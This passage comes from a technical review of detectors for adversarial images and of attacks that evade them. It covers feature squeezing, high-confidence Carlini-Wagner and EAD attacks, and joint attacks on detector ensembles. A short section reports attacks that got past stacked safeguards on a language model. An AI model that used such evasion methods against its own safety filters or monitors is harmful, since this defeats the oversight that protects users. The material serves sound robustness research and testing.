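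Gao and colleagues also explain why a defender can't simply add more randomness. The classifier has to stay accurate on legitimate images whichever random transformation is applied, so defenders usually train it to ignore the transformation. The better it learns this, the less the transformation disrupts adversarial images. Gao and colleagues studied defences that classify the transformed image, but a detector has a similar problem. If random squeezing changes the predictions on legitimate images, the defender has to raise the threshold, which lets adversarial images with larger prediction changes go undetected.

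*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from the defences it examines that randomness rarely helps a defence that wasn't built around it in a principled way. Gao and colleagues, however, see a benefit against attackers who know little about the transformations and can submit only a few images, because random outputs make the attackers' search noisier.

### Repeated attempts

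Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness also gives an attacker a reason to submit the same image again, since each attempt is a new chance to fool the classifier. A fixed classifier would give the same answer every time. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, the probability that it labels the image correctly N times in a row is pᴺ.

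The same reasoning applies to the 17% success rate against the random cutoff. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.83ⁿ, or 53% after four attempts and 84% after ten.

This overstates the attacker's success, because 17% is an average over images, and some are more likely to pass than others. The attack on the fixed detector worked on only 68 of the 100 digits. If all the successes against the random detector came from those 68, and each was equally likely to pass, each would pass 25% of the time. Ten attempts per image would then get about 64 of the 100 through, nearly as many as with no randomness. If instead the same 17 images passed every time, repeated attempts would gain nothing.

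The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. A detector raises an alarm on each failure, so an operator who blocks clients after one or two alarms would stop most of these attackers early. An attacker with many accounts or an offline copy of the system could keep trying.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether random defences need their randomness. They fixed the random seed in three of them, so that every input received the same noise, and attacked the fixed and random versions on CIFAR-10. Two of the defences were about equally robust either way, though for randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, this held only with at least five copies. The third, DiffPure, cleans images with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between two patterns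 brought it back to 83%.

A feature squeezing detector could follow the same approach by rounding every image with several fixed cutoffs and flagging any image whose predictions differ widely. An attacker would have to evade detection at all the cutoffs at once, and resubmitting an image would not help. Each extra cutoff would require one more run of the classifier.

A defender can also keep the transformation fixed but secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes this for software that detects malicious files, because attackers can often guess which of the common preprocessing steps a system uses. The defence encrypts each file with a secret key before the model reads it. A given file always produces the same result, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting it again, but the protection depends on the key staying secret. Encryption can't serve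 as a squeezer, though, because an ordinary classifier couldn't recognise encrypted images, whether legitimate or adversarial.

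## Defeating the detector with high-confidence examples

In March 2018, Sharma and Chen bypassed the final feature squeezing detectors with attacks that don't account for squeezing. They ran standard attacks at stronger settings, so the wrong class outscored the others by a wider margin and often still scored highest after squeezing. On MNIST, this raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate against the detector from 0% to 87%.

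They used the trained classifiers, squeezers and thresholds from the NDSS paper, with 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so Xu and colleagues' objection that the 2017 attack faced an older detector with a looser threshold doesn't apply here.

### The confidence margin

The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared distortion plus c times a penalty f. Carlini and Wagner define the penalty as follows, with Z for the logits and t for the target class:

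f(x′) = max( max over j ≠ t of Z(x′)ⱼ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The difference inside the brackets measures how far the target class trails the best of the other classes, and it turns negative once the target leads. The optimiser can lower the penalty by widening that lead until it reaches κ, where the penalty stops falling at −κ. After that, it can lower the overall objective only by making the alteration smaller.

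Suppose the target's logit is 12 and the next highest is 5, a lead of 7. With κ at 0, the penalty is already at its minimum, so the optimiser shrinks the alteration until the target only just has the highest logit. With κ at 10, the optimiser keeps increasing the lead by another 3, to 10. The untargeted version replaces the bracketed difference with the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

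According to Sharma and Chen, the original evaluation used a κ of 10. A logit lead of 10 over a single rival class already gives a softmax probability of 0.99995, so a lead of 20 or 30 barely raises it. The Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST had an average confidence above 99%, which made a κ of 10 look like a more demanding setting than it was.

Whether a given κ is large also depends on the scale of the network's logits. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits and got an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a defensively distilled one. A lead that is large on the ordinary network, such as 10, is therefore trivial on the distilled one.

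### Why a wider margin survives squeezing

Squeezing usually weakens an adversarial alteration, which reduces the wrong class's lead. If the classifier is almost certain of the wrong class before squeezing, that class must keep a logit lead of about 6.5 over a single rival on every squeezed copy to avoid detection at the MNIST threshold of 0.0029. At the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, the lead can fall to about −0.3, so the image can avoid detection even if the wrong class falls slightly behind.

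Suppose squeezing takes 15 off the lead. The table shows what happens at four margins:

| Lead on the original (κ) | Lead on the squeezed copy | Wrong class's probability on the copy | L1 score | MNIST threshold | CIFAR-10 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 0.007 | 1.99 | flags | flags |
| 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | flags | accepts |
| 20 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | flags | accepts |
| 30 | 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000006 | accepts | accepts |

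In practice the loss varies from image to image, and it may change as the alteration grows. Tightening the threshold would help little, because the attacker can compensate by raising κ slightly.

Classifying a squeezed copy of an input is a little like giving the input to a second network that the attacker never tested, and researchers already knew that higher margins help examples transfer between networks. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as the margin κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to make high-confidence examples on an undefended network and show that they don't fool the defended one.

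How much raising the confidence parameter κ improves transfer depends on the networks. *TREND* (2020) found that low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples transfer poorly because they are tailored to one network, and that raising κ to 30 helped but increased distortion. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compares 18 image classifiers, raising κ improved transfer only slightly and made the attack fail more often on the network it was built for. An adversarial example should survive squeezing more easily than a change of network, because the weights stay the same and the image changes only a little.

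### The elastic-net attack

The second attack in the test was the elastic-net attack, or EAD, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built by adding an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner attack. It minimises:

c · f(x′) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖²

The penalty f is the same, including κ. The new middle term adds up the absolute changes to the pixels, and β sets its weight. When β is 0, the formula is the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack.

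Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the squared L2 distortion term, so the original attack spreads tiny changes across many pixels. The L1 term grows at the same rate however small the change is, so changing a pixel is worthwhile only if it helps the attack enough to outweigh the added penalty.

After every gradient step, EAD resets any pixel within β of its original value to that value and moves every other pixel β closer to its original value. If β is 0.01 and a pixel started at 0.50, the pixel returns to 0.50 if the step moved it to 0.507, and goes back to 0.55 if the step moved it to 0.56.

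The result is larger changes to fewer pixels. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 distortion fell from 22.6 to 13.6, while the L2 distortion rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and the largest change to a pixel rose from 0.51 to 0.85. EAD examples also transferred better at high margins. At EAD's best setting, nearly 99% of its examples made on an undefended network fooled a defensively distilled one, compared with nearly 88% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

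### Results against the detector

The table gives the share of images for which each attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector:

| Images | κ | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, least likely class | EAD, untargeted | EAD, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 7% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 24% | 80% | 78% |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 91% | 95% | 93% |
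| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 6% | 78% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a κ of 10, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack failed on every image in both collections. This matches the original evaluation, in which the detector caught every L2 Carlini-Wagner example on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That result did not hold at higher values of κ.

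Xu and colleagues had run the Carlini-Wagner attacks only with a target. On CIFAR-10, dropping the target while keeping κ at 10 was enough to get 32% of images past the detector. This is more direct evidence that untargeted examples are harder to detect, which the original tests had suggested only by comparing different attacks.

On MNIST, EAD needed a much smaller margin than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Interpolation between the rows of the table gives a κ of about 15 for EAD and about 27 for Carlini-Wagner as the point where half of the untargeted images evade the detector. Since the squeezed copies need a lead of about 6.5, squeezing seems to reduce the lead by roughly 8 for a typical EAD example and roughly 20 for a Carlini-Wagner one. These estimates are rough because they assume that the lead on the original is exactly κ and that only one other class has a non-negligible probability.

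Sharma and Chen credit the L1 term but did not test why it helps. Rounding is a likely reason, because EAD's few large changes push pixels across the 0.5 cutoff more often than many small changes do. Median smoothing should remove the isolated changes, but not those close together.

"Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength" reports that EAD did better in all cases, but its CIFAR-10 results don't support this. At a confidence κ of 50, the Carlini-Wagner attack was ahead by two to four points, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 images.

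They also tested BIM, which has no κ but keeps raising the loss after the label changes, until it runs out of steps. A looser limit on the pixel changes therefore tends to produce a wider lead. In the original CIFAR-10 test, with a limit of 0.008, the detector caught 55% of BIM examples. With a limit of 0.07 and only ten gradient steps per image, every untargeted BIM example evaded the detector. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' earlier suspicion that their squeezers miss larger alterations.

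On MNIST, where BIM needed a limit of 0.9, Sharma and Chen acknowledge that the digits look clearly distorted.

### What counts as a small change

The table compares the distortion in the three studies that attacked the joint detectors without a fixed limit. All the attacks in it are untargeted.

| Images | Attack | Got past the detector | Average L2 | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
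| MNIST | 2017 adaptive attack, threshold 0.3076 | 100% | 4.76 | not reported |
| MNIST | 2017 adaptive attack, threshold 0.0029 | 68% | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 adaptive attack, no non-local means | 100% | 0.60 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, κ = 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.21 |
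| CIFAR-10 | BIM, limit 0.07 | 100% | 1.83 | 0.07 |

The averages for Carlini-Wagner, EAD and BIM seem to cover every example that fooled the classifier, including those the detector flagged, since Sharma and Chen report distortions even for settings at which nothing got past the detector. Including the flagged examples makes little difference in the rows above, where most examples evaded the detector.

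At the tighter MNIST threshold, both attacks that ignored the detector succeeded more often than the one designed to evade it, which worked on only 68% of images. This is further evidence that the 2017 code searched poorly at that threshold.

The three groups use different measures of a small change:

- He and colleagues report the L2 distance. They call 4.76 on MNIST "very small" and describe much smaller distances on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible.
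- Xu and colleagues look at the largest change to any pixel and treat 0.3 as a reasonable limit on MNIST.
- Sharma and Chen set no numerical limit. They ask whether the altered image still looks like the original, and they prefer attacks with a low L1 distortion.

None of them reports a test with human viewers.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already argued against judging visibility only by the largest change to any pixel. They attacked an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples, and compared EAD and PGD examples whose largest change was about 0.8. The L1 distortion averaged 19 for EAD and 271 for PGD, or about 0.02 and 0.35 for each of a digit's 784 pixels. The EAD digits looked much cleaner, while PGD left visible noise even when the largest change was limited to 0.3.

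They also tried retraining the network with higher limits. At 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 11%, about the same as guessing. The usual limit of 0.3 is therefore about the highest at which this kind of training works, not the point at which people start to notice changes.

This is a good argument against treating 0.3 as a test of visibility, but it doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' claim about attacks within that limit. At the settings that got most MNIST images past the detector, the largest change averaged between 0.75 and 1.00, so these results don't bear on that claim. Some of the altered digits would probably look odd to a person, but that matters only if a person checks the images.

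Xu and colleagues had altered digits even more, measured by L2 distance, in their static tests. Their BIM examples on MNIST averaged 4.76 and their L0 Carlini-Wagner examples at least 4.54, compared with 3.26 for the untargeted EAD examples at a κ of 30. If the earlier examples counted as fair tests of the detector, the EAD examples seem to be fair tests too.

The evidence against the detector is stronger on CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues had not tested an adaptive attack or proposed a distortion limit. At a κ of 50, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.13 to 0.28 across the Carlini-Wagner and EAD attacks, or about 33 to 70 steps on the 0–255 scale. This is well above the 8-step limit common in later CIFAR-10 tests. Sharma and Chen describe the distortion as minimal in the untargeted examples and more apparent in the targeted ones, whereas Yu and colleagues acknowledged noticeable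 distortion at a limit of only 0.1.

The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack at a κ of 10 comes closest to the usual limit. The largest change it made to each image averaged 0.033, or just over 8 steps, and 32% of its images evaded the detector. Those images may have had larger changes than average. But the attack minimised L2 distortion rather than the largest change, so an attack designed for the 8-step limit might do better.

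## Combining several weak detectors

In a 2017 paper, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs much more distortion to beat a combination of weak defences than to beat its strongest member. Feature squeezing was one of the three combinations they tested. Beating it took 23% more distortion than beating rounding alone on MNIST, and less than beating rounding alone on CIFAR-10. The other two combinations also failed with little added distortion. Most later tests against fully informed attackers have had similar results, although a detector for image retrieval was harder to beat than the others.

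### A panel of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné's defence, specialists+1, is an ensemble of classifiers trained on different sets of classes. For each class, they ran untargeted FGSM attacks and identified the most common wrong classes that together made up 80% of the mistakes. They trained one specialist on that set of classes and another on all the remaining classes. MNIST has ten digits, so this gives 20 specialists, plus a generalist trained on every digit. They assumed that an attacker can't fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

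The panel handles an image as follows:

1. Every classifier votes for one of the classes it knows.
2. If the generalist and every specialist that knows a certain class all vote for that class, the system averages the prediction vectors of those classifiers only.
3. If no class gets this full agreement, at least one classifier must be wrong, and the system averages the prediction vectors of the whole panel.
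4. The system treats the image as adversarial if the averaged prediction has low confidence.

Each pair of specialists splits the ten digits, so exactly ten specialists can output any given digit. An attacker who wants a 3 therefore has to make those ten and the generalist all predict 3. If any of the eleven predicts another digit, the system averages all 21 classifiers. Ten of them can't output a 3, so the average probability for 3 can't exceed 11/21, or about 52%, which is low enough for the system to detect the attack.

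He and colleagues adapted the Carlini-Wagner loss by adding up the penalties for all the classifiers that know the target class t:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

Here Fⱼ is classifier j, and J is the targeted version of the penalty used against feature squeezing. Unlike rounding, these classifiers all have usable gradients, so the attack can optimise against all eleven at once.

The attack on the panel used a random target for each digit and kept only examples whose confidence exceeded 0.999708, the panel's average on ordinary digits. It succeeded on every digit, with an average L2 distortion of 3.87. Attacking the generalist alone, with its own average confidence on ordinary digits (0.998951) as the minimum, took a distortion of 3.65, so the panel increased the distortion needed by 6%. Part of that increase may come from the panel's higher confidence requirement, which corresponds to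 a logit lead of about 8.1 over a single rival class, compared with 6.9 for the generalist.

The increase was probably small partly because many specialists can't output the correct digit. Suppose the attacker wants the panel to classify a 4 as a 9. A specialist that can output 9 but not 4 has to give a wrong answer, and it may well lean towards 9 before the attacker changes the image. The panel was also weakest against the common mistakes it was built around. For the 33 examples whose target was a digit that the original is often mistaken for, the average distortion was only 3.06.

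The June 2017 preprint by He and colleagues gave a very different comparison, reporting a distortion of 2.50 for the panel, 81% more than for a single classifier. That percentage implies a baseline of 1.38, which is also their average for the untargeted attack on an undefended MNIST classifier. The preprint therefore seems to have compared a targeted attack on the panel with an untargeted attack on one network. It also required the classifiers only to agree, not to each reach a minimum confidence. The final version uses the same kind of attack in both cases, but it covers only MNIST because the panel's design had low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

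### Three unrelated detectors as one model

Feature squeezing and specialists+1 both use members that their designers meant to work together. For the third case, He and colleagues combined three CIFAR-10 detectors from separate groups:

- Gong and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell original images from adversarial ones.
- Metzen and colleagues trained a similar detector on the activations of the network's inner layers instead of on the pixels.
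- Feinman and colleagues, who also proposed dropout disagreement, estimated how densely the training images cluster around an input's values in the final hidden layer.

Carlini and Wagner had already found that each of these three detectors only slightly increases the distortion an attacker needs. The combination rejects an image if any of them flags it.

To attack all three together, He's team merged the classifier and the detectors into a single model with one extra class for adversarial inputs. Each detector j gives a raw score Dⱼ(x), which is positive when the detector flags the image. D(x) is the largest of these scores. If the classifier F has N classes, the merged model G has N + 1:

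G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ for the extra class

If any detector flags the image, D(x) is above 0, so the extra class's logit is higher than every ordinary logit and G predicts the extra class. If no detector flags it, the extra class's logit is below the highest ordinary logit, and G gives the same label as F.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat until its logits are 5 for cat, 8 for dog and 1 for ship. The table shows the scores at that point and after some more optimisation that leaves the logits as they are:

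| | Gong | Metzen | Feinman | D | Extra class | G's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.50 | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 × 8 = 10 | adversarial |
| After | −0.30 | −0.10 | −1.50 | −0.10 | 0.90 × 8 = 7.2 | dog |

The attacker can now run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G with "dog" as the target. The attack succeeds if "dog" scores higher than "cat", "ship" and the extra class, which means it has fooled the classifier and all three detectors. The gradient for the extra class comes from whichever detector currently has the highest score, so once the attack has lowered that score enough, it moves on to the next detector. The construction needs the top logit to be positive, which the attacker can ensure by adding the same constant to every logit without changing the predictions.

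The average L2 distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 on the undefended network to 0.18 on the merged model. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.18 is less than one step per colour value on the 0–255 scale. He and colleagues write that beating the strongest detector alone takes almost as much distortion, but they give no figures for the individual detectors. The combination therefore took little distortion to beat, but we can't tell from these figures how much it improved on its strongest detector.

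### Partial transfer and joint optimisation

He and colleagues suspected that transfer made the attacker's task easier. They made adversarial examples against each detector separately and measured how often those examples also fooled the others:

| Examples made against | Fool Gong | Fool Metzen | Fool Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

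Feinman's detector is the weakest of the three, so almost all adversarial examples that fool either of the others also fool it. Examples made only against Feinman's detector rarely fool the other two.

An attacker who simply reuses examples made against one detector will often fail to fool all three. Of the examples made against Metzen's detector, 51% fool Gong's and 92% fool Feinman's, so between 43% and 51% fool all three. Of those made against Feinman's, at most 18% do. A defender who tested the combination only with such examples would see it catch about half of them or more, and might conclude that combining the detectors had worked.

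Joint optimisation succeeds where transfer falls short because the attacker searches for one image that meets all the conditions at once. The change this requires is usually smaller than the sum of the changes needed to evade each detector separately. Suppose evading one detector takes a change of 0.10 in one direction, and evading another takes 0.10 in a perpendicular direction. Evading both takes √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. If the same change evades both detectors, 0.10 is enough. The attacker faces a much harder problem only when evading one detector makes another more likely to flag the image. An image with thousands of pixel values gives the attacker many ways to avoid such conflicts, unless the detectors are built to create them.

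Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found the same difference between partial transfer and a joint attack. The attack reverses the usual goal by changing an image so much that people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier keeps its original, correct label. The detectors measure Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary images, scaled by how much the features normally vary. Two use the network's second-to-last layer, one with a single estimate of that variation for all classes and one with a separate estimate for each class. A third uses an earlier layer. Each detector flagged 4% to 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

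| What the attack took into account | Second-to-last layer, shared estimate | Second-to-last layer, estimate per class | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Second-to-last layer, shared estimate | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Both layers, shared estimates | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of altered images that each detector flagged. Attacking one detector also defeated the other detector on the same layer and got most images past the one on the earlier layer. Adding a second term to the loss got the remaining images past that detector too, and the classifier's label never changed. This attack is easier than an ordinary one because it only has to preserve a label that is already correct. The detectors also all measure nearly the same thing, so the result is weaker evidence about combinations of very different detectors.

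In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark that tests seven detectors of AI-generated images, attacks made on one detector transferred mainly to others with a similar architecture. Combining detectors with similar architectures therefore adds little protection, even against an attacker who knows only one of them.

### False alarms add up

A combination that rejects an image when any member flags it also collects every member's false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5% of legitimate images, and they do so independently, the combination flags:

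1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

If three detectors each flag 5% of legitimate images, and an image is rejected when any of them flags it, the combined false positive rate is between 5% and 15%. It is 5% if the detectors always flag the same images and 15% if they never do. With ten such detectors making independent errors, the rate is about 40%.

To bring the combined false positive rate of three independent detectors back to 5%, the defender has to hold each one to about 1.7%, which makes each detector less sensitive. Feature squeezing instead applies one threshold to the largest score across the squeezers, so its 5% target already covers them all.

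False positives can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Borji at first set the threshold of the per-class detector on the same images used to fit it. The detector then flagged every image altered by the adaptive attack, but it also flagged 77% of new legitimate images. With a properly set threshold, it no longer appeared robust.

Any-flags voting remains a popular idea. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) proposes it for malware detection, using one model trained against changes to a program's extracted features and another trained against changes to the program file itself. The paper argues that evading both would be hard, but it leaves testing the combination to future work and notes that false positives need checking.

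### How far the 2017 conclusion reaches

*Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (He et al., 2017) concludes that combining weak defences "does not automatically improve" robustness, a narrower claim than its title suggests. The preprint had said that combining does not "significantly" improve it. The paper's three examples can refute the idea that combining is enough, but they can't rule out every combination, and the paper leaves open that someone may find one that works.

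The quality of the individual detectors matters too. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tested detectors of malicious Android software against 26 attacks. Combining classifiers made them more robust when the individual classifiers were already robust enough. But attacks that combined methods still evaded the strengthened detectors, and noticeably reduced detection by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

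Combining detectors often helps against static attacks. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) combined three detectors that examine a network's hidden layers and found that each caught some adversarial examples the others missed. They used logistic regression to turn the detectors' scores into one weighted score, which avoids the false alarms that come from flagging an input whenever any one detector does. The combination separated adversarial from legitimate images best in 22 of 24 settings. In one of the harder settings, Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes), it had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the best single detector.

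However, even when nobody is trying to evade it, a combination of detectors can do far worse than its best member if its weights don't suit the attack. Craighero and colleagues fitted everything on FGSM examples and then tested on BIM examples from CIFAR-100. On one network, the combination's AUC was only 0.60. One member alone scored 0.98, but the learned weights gave too much influence to another that scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

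They didn't test adaptive attacks, and said only that they expected such different detectors to be hard to fool together. But the three detectors in the 2017 experiment also differed from one another, and that did little to protect them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks and then fail once an attacker includes the detectors' scores in the attack's objective.

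### Many diverse members

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier combinations had too few members. Their framework uses many "weak defences", each a classifier trained on images altered by one transformation, such as a rotation, a shift or a noise filter. They built 72 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. ATHENA tries to find the correct label rather than reject the image, either by majority vote or by averaging the classifiers' outputs.

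Adding members helped against attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence. In repeated random draws of 2 to 14 members on CIFAR-100, the worst combination's error rate on one set of Carlini-Wagner examples fell from 50% to 26% as the number of members grew. In most tests, mixtures of different transformations also beat sets of only rotations or only shifts. An averaging version with 12 members hindered HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. With the same number of queries, the attack's final images were 1.4 to 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance.

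To test the majority vote against an attacker with full knowledge, Meng and colleagues used a greedy attack:

1. Pick a member that still labels the image correctly.
2. Compute a small FGSM step against that member and add it to the image.
3. Stop if the image is now too far from the original.
4. Otherwise, cross off every member that now gives a wrong label, and repeat until enough members are wrong.

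Meng and colleagues measured distance as the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the original image. With distance limited to 0.05, the attack fooled the 22-member vote on 7.4% of 500 CIFAR-100 images. With a limit of 0.275, it fooled the vote on 71.8%, and the average example fooled 18 of the 22 members. Meng and colleagues describe these examples as heavily distorted. Each took 34 seconds to make, about 170 times as long as one that ignored the defence.

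The size and variety of the panel did make it harder to attack, but probably by less than the results of this attack suggest. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, however little the pixel matters, and the greedy method adds up steps computed for one member at a time. The attack that worked on specialists+1 used a summed loss to search for a single change that works against all the members. Meng and colleagues also tried this kind of attack on the averaging version, using expectation over transformation. It succeeded more often as they gave the attacker access to more members, without needing larger changes to the images.

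A majority vote is also easier to evade than any-flags voting, because an attacker has to fool just over half the members rather than all of them. But one oversensitive member can't reject a legitimate image by itself.

Meng and colleagues argued that a detector would catch the heavily distorted examples. When they added Feinman's detector on MNIST, it flagged 89.8% of the examples from the full-knowledge attack. But that attack accounted only for the voting members and did not adapt to the detector. In the 2017 experiment, Feinman's detector was the easiest of the three detectors to fool.

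### Criteria that pull against each other

Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, come closest to a combination whose members make conflicting demands. Their detector protects image search. The search system's network turns each image into a string of bits, called a hash code, and returns the stored images whose codes differ from it in the fewest bits. The detector rejects an image if it fails any of three tests:

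- Distance: the image's code should be close to the codes of the images it retrieves. Untargeted attacks tend to push the code far away from everything.
- Rounding gap: before the network's outputs become bits, they are numbers between −1 and 1, and for ordinary images they don't sit exactly at the ends. Targeted attacks push them almost exactly to −1 or 1.
- Prediction inconsistency: blurring the image should not change the network's output much. This is the same idea as feature squeezing.

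Against static attacks on CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, the blur test alone missed 26.9% of targeted examples, and the three tests together missed 0.4%. A version of feature squeezing with only a median filter missed 54.3%. The rounding gap was designed to catch targeted attacks, and the distance test was designed to catch untargeted ones. In a separate experiment with a larger distortion limit, adding the rounding gap to the blur test raised detection of targeted examples from 75% to 98%. Adding the distance test instead raised detection of untargeted examples from 82% to 99%.

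Xiao and colleagues then attacked the whole detector with a joint loss, using BPDA for gradients. One term moves the image's code towards a target code, another widens the rounding gap, and a third keeps the blurred and unblurred outputs close. The first two conflict, because the surest way to match a target code is to push every output to −1 or 1, which closes the gap. At the best setting they found, the detector flagged only about 40% of the examples, but the attack produced a working example only about 45% of the time. If the 40% applies to the working examples, about 27% of all attempts worked and went undetected.

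That is a better result than any of the 2017 combinations achieved, but the attack could have been stronger. Its second term keeps widening the rounding gap even after the image passes that test. A loss that stopped at the threshold, as the Carlini-Wagner penalty stops at κ, would interfere less with optimising for the other two goals. Xiao and colleagues also tried only a few weightings of the three terms.

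### Layered safeguards in 2026

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured what a combination adds for language models. Developers often place several safeguards around a model to block harmful requests, and any one of them can stop a request. Suppose two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is:

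p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each let through 10% of adversarial inputs and fail independently, 1% get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. People who argue for stacking safeguards usually assume a correlation near zero.

The formula applies only when both safeguards face the same inputs. An attacker who knows about the whole combination can look for new inputs that pass every safeguard in it, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked combinations directly. They used Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with weak safety training, so that attacks would succeed often enough to compare safeguards. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

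Six safeguards together reduced the attack's success rate to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The rate predicted from separate tests of each safeguard was 47%, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement when the attacker faced all six at once. A seventh safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, reduced the success rate to 3% by itself. Adding the other six lowered it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The seventh safeguard was less effective against a different attack, which got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

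Defences can also interfere with each other. *Landseer* (2026) tests combinations of defences applied at different stages of a model's development. It finds that removing outliers after training conflicts with adversarial training, but removing them before training works well with it. It also reports a clear gain from applying robustness techniques both during and after training rather than at only one of those stages.

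In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, interference between safeguards mainly caused false alarms. When each safeguard was tested alone, the strictest one led the system to refuse 39% of harmless requests. Across all these separate tests, 60% of harmless requests were refused at least once, but the full stack refused 83%. Some safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused separately.

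## Later image detectors that compare predictions

Feature squeezing applies the same few filters to every image. Later detectors also rely on a comparison, but they changed what is compared. One adjusts the filter to each image, and another compares the image with realistic edits of itself. A third compares two classifiers, and a fourth compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. All four did well against static attacks, which aren't designed to evade the detector. Outside researchers completely defeated the detector that compares two classifiers. For the other three, the results against attacks designed to evade them come from their own developers.

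### Adjusting the filter to the image

In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) round pixel values and smooth images much as feature squeezing does, but choose the filter's strength for each image. In one of their examples, fooling a classifier on a plain handwritten digit took a change at least 50 times as large as on a colour photograph, so a filter strong enough for the digit could ruin the photograph.

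They measure an image's complexity by its entropy, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with shade i:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

An image that is 80% black and 20% white has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. One that uses all 256 shades equally often has the maximum of 8. The entropy determines the filter:

| Entropy | Shades kept | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | no |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | no |
| Above 5 | 6 | yes |

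The smoothing step averages 13 rounded pixels in a cross-shaped window. For each pixel, the detector then keeps the rounded or smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original. The classifier labels the original image and the filtered copy, and the detector rejects the image if the labels differ.

Comparing labels needs no threshold on the L1 score, though Liang and colleagues still used FGSM examples to choose the entropy cut-offs. On MNIST, label comparison is also easier to evade, because the wrong class only has to remain the top prediction on the filtered copy, while evading feature squeezing requires it to be the top prediction by a wide margin.

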